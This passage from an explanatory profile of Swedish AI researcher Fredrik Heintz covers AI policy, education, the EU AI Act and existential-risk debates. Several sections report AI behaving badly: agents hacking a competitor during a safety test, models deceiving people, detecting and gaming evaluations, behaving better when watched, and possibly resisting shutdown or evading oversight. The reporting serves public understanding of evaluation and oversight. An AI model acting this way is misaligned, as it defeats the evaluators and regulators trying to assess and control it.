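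Lund's other main complaint was that the Commission had not defined AI and had more or less equated it with generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images. Public money could then lock Sweden into one kind of technology. The charge is somewhat too strong, because the roadmap does mention other kinds of AI, including cancer diagnosis and the Swedish Tax Agency's methods for finding errors in tax returns. If it is broadly right, though, the Commission neglected much of Heintz's own field, which includes non-generative AI such as the logic that monitors a drone in flight. The contact listed on Lund's response is Stefan Larsson, who knows Heintz's work and has written with him on transparency.

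Lund also found little detailed evidence for the benefits. *AI-kommissionens Färdplan för Sverige* (2025), the official version of the Commission's report, cites a consultancy's estimate, commissioned by Google, that full use of generative AI could raise Sweden's GDP by about 9% within ten years, compared with 2% if the country delays. The Commission acknowledged that it could not say exactly how its proposals corresponded to the assumptions behind such estimates. It therefore had a detailed budget but no comparable figure for what Sweden would gain. The index ranking does not show this either. As Lund pointed out, the United States ranks first, but the Commission gave no evidence that AI had made American authorities better at serving the public.

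The state research institute RISE disputed the claim that Sweden is rich in data. In its *Remissvar avseende AI-kommissionens slutbetänkande* (2025), RISE argued that the claim is true mainly of official registers, and that technical, organisational, legal and financial obstacles often make even those hard to use. The Commission had also complained about poor access, so the two disagreed mostly about the remedy. The Commission concentrated on secrecy and data protection law, while RISE thought the main difficulties were organisational and called the proposed measures insufficient or unclear. The budget supports RISE's view, because changing a law is cheap but SEK 4 million a year will not pay for many authorities to clean, label and standardise their records.

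RISE supported the AI workshop and the AI factory, though it noted that Finland's AI factory is ten times as large as Sweden's. It also recommended more money for applied research, which RISE itself does.

The Commission completed its assignment in February 2025, months before Lund and RISE responded, and Heintz does not seem to have answered the critics in public. The government has partly addressed Lund's concern about evaluation by requiring 25 agencies to report on how they used AI, how it had changed their work and what risks it brought.

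### European research money

Heintz influences European research funding mainly through Adra, the EU partnership for AI, data and robotics, which five European organisations founded in 2021. He is Adra's vice president for AI research. In 2023, he sat on its board and led a working group on one part of Horizon Europe. Horizon Europe is the EU's research programme for 2021–2027 and has a budget of more than 95 billion euros.

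The European Commission distributes this money through calls for proposals. Each call describes a problem, and research teams compete for a grant to work on it, so whoever helps write the call influences which research can be funded. Heintz's group worked on the text of these calls with the Commission, and Adra's member organisations commented on it. Heintz told WASP that in one round "we received an entirely new call based on what we believed was needed".

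He also said many researchers do not know they can influence calls this way, and that those who want to must always be available and ready to change direction quickly. That favours institutions that can spare the staff. Linköping University is a member of Adra and receives Horizon Europe grants, which creates the same conflict of interest as with TAILOR's roadmap. The best safeguards are to publish who proposed what and to have people other than the proposers choose the winners.

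### AI sovereignty in healthcare

Heintz says most clearly what he wants Europe to build in *A European artificial intelligence sovereignty agenda for healthcare* (Felländer-Tsai, Loutfi and colleagues, 2026), an opinion article he wrote with four co-authors for an orthopaedics journal. They argued that Europe depends too heavily on a few foreign technology companies. The EU has passed strict laws on AI, they wrote, but "regulation without capability is a recipe for dependence". In their view, Europe will have little bargaining power if others design and control the models, data systems and chips.

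They do not want Europe to copy the largest American models. They recommend small, open models that a hospital can inspect, adapt to its own language and specialty, and run on its own computers, so that patient data need not leave the building. To get there, they propose three things:

- an EU fund for such models, with long-term mandates instead of short projects
- shared computing power, data and algorithms for universities, smaller companies and public bodies
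- tools that build legal compliance and auditing into a model from the start

The article opens with the real case of an elderly patient who fell and hurt a shoulder. An AI program found a fracture in the X-ray, and the radiologist confirmed it. Neither reported that the shoulder was also dislocated. An emergency doctor with little experience of reading X-rays trusted the report, and an orthopaedic surgeon gave advice without seeing the images. Two weeks later, new X-rays showed the dislocation, which had been visible in the first ones. By then, the patient had a complete tear in the shoulder tendons and had lost much of the shoulder's movement.

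Felländer-Tsai and colleagues blame this partly on anchoring, the tendency to stick to the first finding and stop looking for others. The case supports their demands for better training and for European performance standards for such programs, but it does not support sovereignty. A European program could have missed the same dislocation, and the radiologist could have trusted it just as much.

The argument for sovereignty has to rest on control instead. A hospital that runs its own open model can keep using it if a foreign supplier raises its prices, changes the product or withdraws it. The hospital would still depend on foreign chips, and the article does not compare small models with the best large ones on medical tasks. If the large ones are clearly more accurate, choosing independence would mean worse care for patients. The Swedish AI Commission was more cautious. It wanted Sweden to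 build up its own capability in key areas but also keep its access to American AI platforms.

In December 2026, when Heintz's robotics institute won its funding, he told Linköping University that "the EU and Sweden can't afford to delay taking this step". His reasons were that the United States and China are investing heavily while AI develops fast, and that Sweden is short of workers in forestry, mining, factories and healthcare. He also wanted people to separate the real technological shift from the hype.

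The labour shortage is a better reason for Sweden to fund robotics research than other countries' spending, which does not show that Sweden would spend its own money well. But the shortage is a reason to use robots, which Sweden could buy abroad. The case for doing the research at home depends on whether foreign robots will work well in Swedish forests and mines, and on how much Sweden wants to control machines that its welfare system may come to need.

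### What everyone should know

Heintz thinks everyone should understand what AI means and how it can be useful. He also wants every university student to learn the AI relevant to their subject. For example, a law student might learn when to distrust a model's summary of a judgment, and a biology student might learn how to test a model's prediction about a protein.

He has worked on this at most levels of education, according to Linköping University:

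- **Schools:** In 2018, he was a co-author of *Computational Thinking for All*, about scaling up the teaching of computational thinking to all pupils in a major Swedish city. Computational thinking means breaking a problem into steps precise enough for a computer to follow. The paper won a prize at SIGCSE, a leading conference on computing education. It is an experience report, a type of paper that describes how a project went, so it is better evidence on how to organise such teaching than on how much pupils gain from it.
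- **The public:** He is responsible at Linköping for Elements of AI, a free online course for beginners that began in Finland.
- **Universities:** He designed Linköping's five-year degree in software engineering. He also used to direct WASP-ED, a programme for developing university education in AI and other new technologies, which had a grant of SEK 18.6 million for 2022–2025.

The government has adopted part of this agenda. Universities must now report on how they are bringing AI into their courses, and the government's strategy says that older pupils should learn about the risks and opportunities of AI. The government wants younger pupils to learn mainly without screens, but teachers can still introduce computational thinking with paper and spoken instructions.

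Language models have made it harder to decide what to teach, because a student can now hand in correct work without understanding it. Heintz's 2026 paper on AI literacy with Hugo-Henrik Hachem and others, *The Dizzy Spells of AI*, has "intellectual independence" in its subtitle. Bringula and Heintz (2026) apply a similar idea to programming in *Large language model-assisted modern programming pedagogy model*. They propose that teachers let students use language models but change the teaching, exercises and examinations so that students still have to think. They also want teachers and students to agree on what counts as acceptable use.

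In their sample exercise, beginners write a program that finds the largest number in a list, without using the ready-made command for it. They first write a version alone. They may then ask ChatGPT for hints or an explanation of an error, but not for the complete program. They test and revise their code, then hand in the first version, their prompts and a short explanation of each change. The teacher can then ask them to explain the program aloud and predict what it will do.

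An example that is not in the paper shows why the last step matters. A common beginner's program for finding the largest number in a list starts with 0 and replaces it whenever a number in the list is larger. This correctly gives 8 for the list 3, 8, 5, but it gives 0 for −4, −2, −9, and 0 is not in that list. A student who understands the program can predict this error and fix it by starting from the first number in the list, while a student who copied the program probably cannot. The written material is weaker evidence, since a language model can also write a convincing account of how someone learned.

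Bringula and Heintz acknowledge that all this could overload teachers, especially in large classes, and that students might focus on the paperwork. They have not yet tested the model. Some of the studies they cite found that students improved when they learned with language models, but at least two of these had no comparison group, so the students might have improved as much without language models. They suggest comparing how well students program with and without AI. This would test whether students keep the skill when they no longer have the assistant, which matters most here.

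## How dangerous does he think AI is, and how should it be regulated?

In September 2026, Heintz told *Aktuellt*, a news programme on Swedish public television, that the risk of AI wiping out humanity is "low", though he does not rule it out (Söderlund, 2026, *Svensk professor om AI-risken*). He is not afraid of extinction, but he sees reason to worry about how unpredictable some models are. He also said that outsiders have very little insight into the systems and that there are few third parties to evaluate them. He thinks more outside evaluation would make AI more transparent and easier to understand.

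The debate had intensified after AI agents hacked a competitor during a safety test. OpenAI, which was directly involved in the incident, and its rival Anthropic called for slower development, and Elon Musk agreed. A researcher resigned to avoid contributing to a technology that might, at worst, destroy humanity. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta saw no reason to slow down. Donald Trump dismissed the warnings as a bluff, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia sided with him. Heintz was less worried than those calling for slower development, but more worried than Trump.

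Söderlund's summary of Heintz's view gives no probability or date for "low". The word could mean one chance in a million or one in fifty, and those odds call for very different precautions.

The Swedish AI Commission had discussed the same question in its 2024 roadmap, which Heintz signed with the other members. The commission thought AI might eventually reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do a wide variety of tasks and is far more capable than the systems of 2024. It accepted that society should take concerns about existential risk into account, but regretted that parts of the public debate had focused on "speculative risks with very low probability". A 2023 open letter had called for a pause in training the most powerful models, and the commission repeated the objection that malicious actors would ignore a pause and gain from it.

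The change from "very low" in 2024 to "low" in 2026 does not show that Heintz has become more worried, because the two terms are close and the earlier one was the Commission's. The Commission also gave no argument for "very low", and it needed one because nobody has good data on the probability of a speculative risk.

### Häggström's case for more precaution

Olle Häggström, the mathematician who criticised the EU's ethics guidelines, thinks the risk is far from low. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, judged it to be "well into the realm of double-digit percentages". He was not writing about Heintz, but his argument is a good test of Heintz's position. It has three premises:

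- **1a.** It is possible to build a machine that is vastly better than a human at the kinds of thinking needed to take over the world.
- **1b.** This is achievable in the not-too-distant future.
- **2.** Unless people make sure that such a machine's goals agree with human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

If all three premises are true, building ever more capable AI without solving the problem in premise 2 risks a conflict that humans could lose.

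In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) argued for premise 1a on the grounds that evolution produced human intelligence by crude trial and error, so it would be strange if the human brain were the best possible one. If thinking is information processing, a computer can do it too.

He acknowledges that premise 1b is more debatable. His evidence is that the length of the tasks AI models can complete has grown exponentially. He also thinks progress could become much faster once AI does AI research as well as people do.

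Premise 2 rests on both theory and experiments. In theory, a very intelligent machine can have almost any goal, because intelligence helps it reach a goal but doesn't determine which goal it has. Many different goals also lead to the same intermediate steps. For example, an AI that makes paperclips and an AI that looks for cancer drugs would both do better if they had more computers and nobody switched them off. In experiments, current models sometimes deceive people or pursue unwanted goals even though their developers tried to train this out of them.

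Häggström then asked how much risk is acceptable. He imagined a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising bridge, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse. With AI the benefits are much greater, but so are the stakes, and AI companies have not asked the rest of humanity for permission.

A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people means 8,000 deaths on average. Häggström took this figure seriously but did not treat it as decisive, since multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses can lead to absurd conclusions. He also discussed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2% risk of extinction because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström objected that such risks add up. If every new model had a 2% chance of ending the world, humanity would have a 49% chance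 of surviving 35 of them.

### What Heintz could reply

Heintz could accept all three premises and still call the risk low, because they show that a risk exists but give little indication of its size. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that someone builds such a machine this century, a 20% chance that its goals are then dangerous, and a 10% chance that nobody stops it in time. The total risk is then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1%. That is low in ordinary language, but it is also the risk that the taxi passenger refused, and it corresponds to 80 million deaths on average. Heintz and Häggström may disagree about the probability, but even if Heintz is right that it is low, that does not settle how much precaution is due.

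The replies that follow are reconstructions, apart from the call for outside evaluation, which is Heintz's own.

He could attack premise 1b by pointing to robots, which he has described as not yet reliable. A machine that cannot work in a forest or on a building site would have trouble running the world. But Häggström answers that AI agents already have access to the internet, and that an AI without robots could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. The objection is also weak because it depends on slow progress, and AI has improved quickly in 2026.

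Heintz's own research suggests a better reply, to premise 2. His flight monitors check a drone from outside, so they don't depend on the drone having good goals. If people could monitor a very capable AI the same way, its goals would matter less. But someone has to write the limits, and the first cargo rule in his thesis had a gap. A capable AI with different goals might search for such gaps, which the helicopter did not do.

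Another possible reply to Häggström, that holding back has its own dangers, is weak. The Swedish AI Commission did call a passive approach "the worst and most risky option", but it was writing about whether Sweden would make use of AI. A country can use existing AI in its hospitals and schools and still support limits on developing the most powerful models.

The Commission's objection to a pause is stronger, at least against a voluntary pause that only careful companies would respect, but it is weaker against an agreement that governments can verify and enforce. It also concerns only one remedy, not the size of the risk.

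Some of Heintz's Swedish colleagues have argued that focusing on existential risk distracts from present harms. *Why We Shouldn't Pause Research on AI* (Dignum, Balkenius and colleagues, 2023), which Heintz did not co-write, called for giving priority to AI's actual impact rather than causing alarm about theoretical risks from superintelligence. Häggström replied that attention to one kind of risk need not reduce attention to the other. He cited a study which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023, after two well-known open letters about extreme risks. He also cited an experiment in which people who had first read about such risks became more willing to support work on present ones. He accepted that neither study is conclusive, but together they make the distraction argument doubtful.

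The two things Heintz said on television are also in tension. If outsiders have too little insight to understand the systems, they also have too little to be confident that the risk is low. He could answer that his estimate does not depend on the details of any model, because killing every human would be extremely difficult for anyone. That is a reasonable answer about extinction, but existential risk also includes a permanent loss of control, which would not require killing everyone.

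Häggström wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a model. Heintz's call for outside evaluation is compatible with this but weaker, because an evaluator can examine a model without having the power to stop its release.

### What outside evaluators can find

Heintz was a senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report in 2025 and 2026. World leaders mandated the series at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England because they wanted a shared scientific basis for decisions about general-purpose AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The 2026 edition covers only risks from the most capable models, while the 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment.

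Heintz's role as a senior adviser does not reveal whether his views are closer to those of Geoffrey Hinton or Arvind Narayanan, who were both among the 24 senior advisers to the 2026 edition. Hinton considers the replacement of humans by smarter machines a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, while Narayanan, of Princeton University, is known for his scepticism about such predictions. The senior advisers comment on a draft, and the writers decide what to do with the comments. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) made no specific policy recommendations and warned that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any individual adviser.

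The 2026 edition found that current systems were not capable of causing a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). They would have to become much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. This supports Heintz's "low" more strongly for early 2026 than for the years ahead. Bengio and colleagues thought that progress until 2030 might slow down, continue or accelerate dramatically, and Axios noted recent cases of AI agents that acted autonomously and maliciously.

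The findings on evaluation are more awkward for Heintz. Bengio and colleagues reported that reliable testing before release had become harder. Models more often detect that they are being tested, and they exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous abilities could be missed.

Testing can miss dangerous behaviour even when a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose a model does something dangerous at random in one task out of 100,000. An evaluator who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will do something dangerous about 100 times a day. If the model also behaves better whenever it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind may not help. Häggström calls this kind of testing circular, because evaluators can trust the results only if they already know that the model is not deceiving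 them.

Outside evaluation is still useful because it makes it harder for a company to hide bad results or choose only tests its model passes. But to catch a deceptive model, evaluators also need to see how the company trained it, what happens inside it and what it does after release. Heintz's word "insight" is broad enough to include all this, which goes beyond the usual testing of a finished product.

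The Swedish AI Commission proposed an independent institute for AI security that could do some of this work in Sweden, with SEK 30 million a year and a research fund of SEK 50 million. The institute would publish an annual report on the most important risks, develop guidelines, and be able to host a laboratory for security tests. It would also have a duty to speak up when research showed that a risk was imaginary or exaggerated.

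That duty is sensible for risks with plenty of evidence, such as fraud, but nobody can collect statistics on extinction. For extinction, the institute would have to rely on warning signs, such as a model that resists being switched off in an experiment, and it should not treat a lack of past disasters as proof that a risk is imaginary.

### What he wants from the law

Bengio and colleagues described an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may lock in rules that do not work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for firm evidence. Heintz addressed the need for evidence in 2022, when he called for laws based on knowledge. He also told Linköping University that experts should have the opportunity to influence such laws.

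The EU's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, shows why this is difficult. It bans some uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. Companies that break the rules can face large fines. The European Commission designed the Act in 2021 as a product safety law. A company has to check that a high-risk system meets the requirements before selling it, much as a toy maker does with a toy.

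This works best when a product has a known purpose, but a language model has many uses, from writing a poem to screening a job applicant. Larsson (2023) described in *Reglering av AI* how general-purpose AI entered the text only when national governments and the European Parliament amended the draft. He called this a "pacing problem", meaning that technology changes faster than the law. The Swedish agency that published his study thanked Heintz, among others, for discussions and interviews, but the conclusions are Larsson's.

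Heintz's principle therefore also needs to include a way to update laws as knowledge changes, because a law based on the best knowledge available in 2021 can be out of date two years later. Larsson examined several ways to do this, including supervised trials of new technology and powers for the European Commission to amend details later. Such powers make the law easier to update, but they make it harder for companies to know which rules will apply to them.

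Larsson also found that Parliament and the national governments explicitly referred to the 2019 ethics guidelines in their versions of the Act. Heintz helped write those guidelines, so he is an example of the expert influence he asked for. Researchers can estimate how often a model misbehaves, but their expertise gives them no special authority to decide how much risk everyone else should accept. Häggström wants that decision to have democratic consent, after election campaigns in which AI risk is a central issue.

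In 2025 Heintz visited Brazil, which was preparing its own AI law. O Mundo Diplomático reported that he would meet legislators and experts in Brasília and São Paulo and present the EU's approach and the Swedish roadmap. He said he was "more than interested" in meeting the people working on regulation. The article described his plans, not what he later told the lawmakers.

The roadmap he took with him was ambivalent about that model. The Swedish AI Commission wanted Sweden to insist that EU rules must not hamper European competitiveness "unless there are very strong reasons". It complained that companies had delayed or cancelled launching several AI services because of EU rules on AI and data. In its press slides, it listed "Europe's fast regulation" among the things that set AI apart from earlier technological shifts, along with Sweden's late start and lack of leading technology companies.

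But the Commission wanted to keep the Act. It valued having one set of rules, since a company expanding in Europe would otherwise have to deal with up to 27. It also thought that the bans and the strict rules for high-risk systems were important for people's long-term trust in AI and in the public bodies that use it. It asked for lighter and clearer rules, applied in the same way by every member state.

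The exception for "very strong reasons" makes the Commission's view of regulation depend on its view of risk. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1%, preventing it is a very strong reason to regulate, and the harm to competitiveness looks small. A rule that delays a useful product needs some other justification if the chance is negligible.

Heintz's emphasis has been somewhat different. In his 2026 article on healthcare, he called for more European capability, which is compatible with keeping the laws. The article does not show whether he wants the EU to delay or simplify the AI Act.

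### The Scientific Panel

Since 1 June 2026, Heintz has had a formal role in applying the Act through the Scientific Panel. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), the panel has 60 independent experts and focuses on general-purpose AI. Its legal basis is Article 68 of the Act and a 2025 regulation that sets out the details.

The panel advises national authorities and the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose AI. It helps them decide which models count as especially risky and how to evaluate them. It can also alert the AI Office to systemic risks, meaning dangers that come from the most capable models and could spread widely across the EU. For example, if panel members learn that a new model can carry out cyberattacks and that its developer did not report this, they can warn the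 AI Office, which can then demand information or evaluate the model itself. The panel cannot fine a company or take a model off the market.

Members serve in a personal capacity for two years, and the European Commission can renew their terms. ELLIS (2026), a European network of AI researchers, lists Heintz as "representing Sweden", but this refers to his nationality; he does not speak for the Swedish government. No country may have more than three nationals on the panel, and Sweden has three: Heintz, Markus Anderljung and Hjalmar Wijk.

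The panel is close to what Heintz asked for in 2022, since it uses researchers' knowledge in applying the law. It also partly addresses his complaint about the lack of outside scrutiny. But the European Commission requires members to sign a declaration of confidentiality, so they may learn things about a model that they cannot tell the public. Regulators could become better informed while everyone else still has little insight into the models.

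On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which people had lost control of models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and monitorability, which is how well people can follow what a model is doing. One way to monitor a model is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this works only while that reasoning matches what the model then does. The European Commission published the meeting's topics but not who argued what, so Heintz's part in it is unknown.
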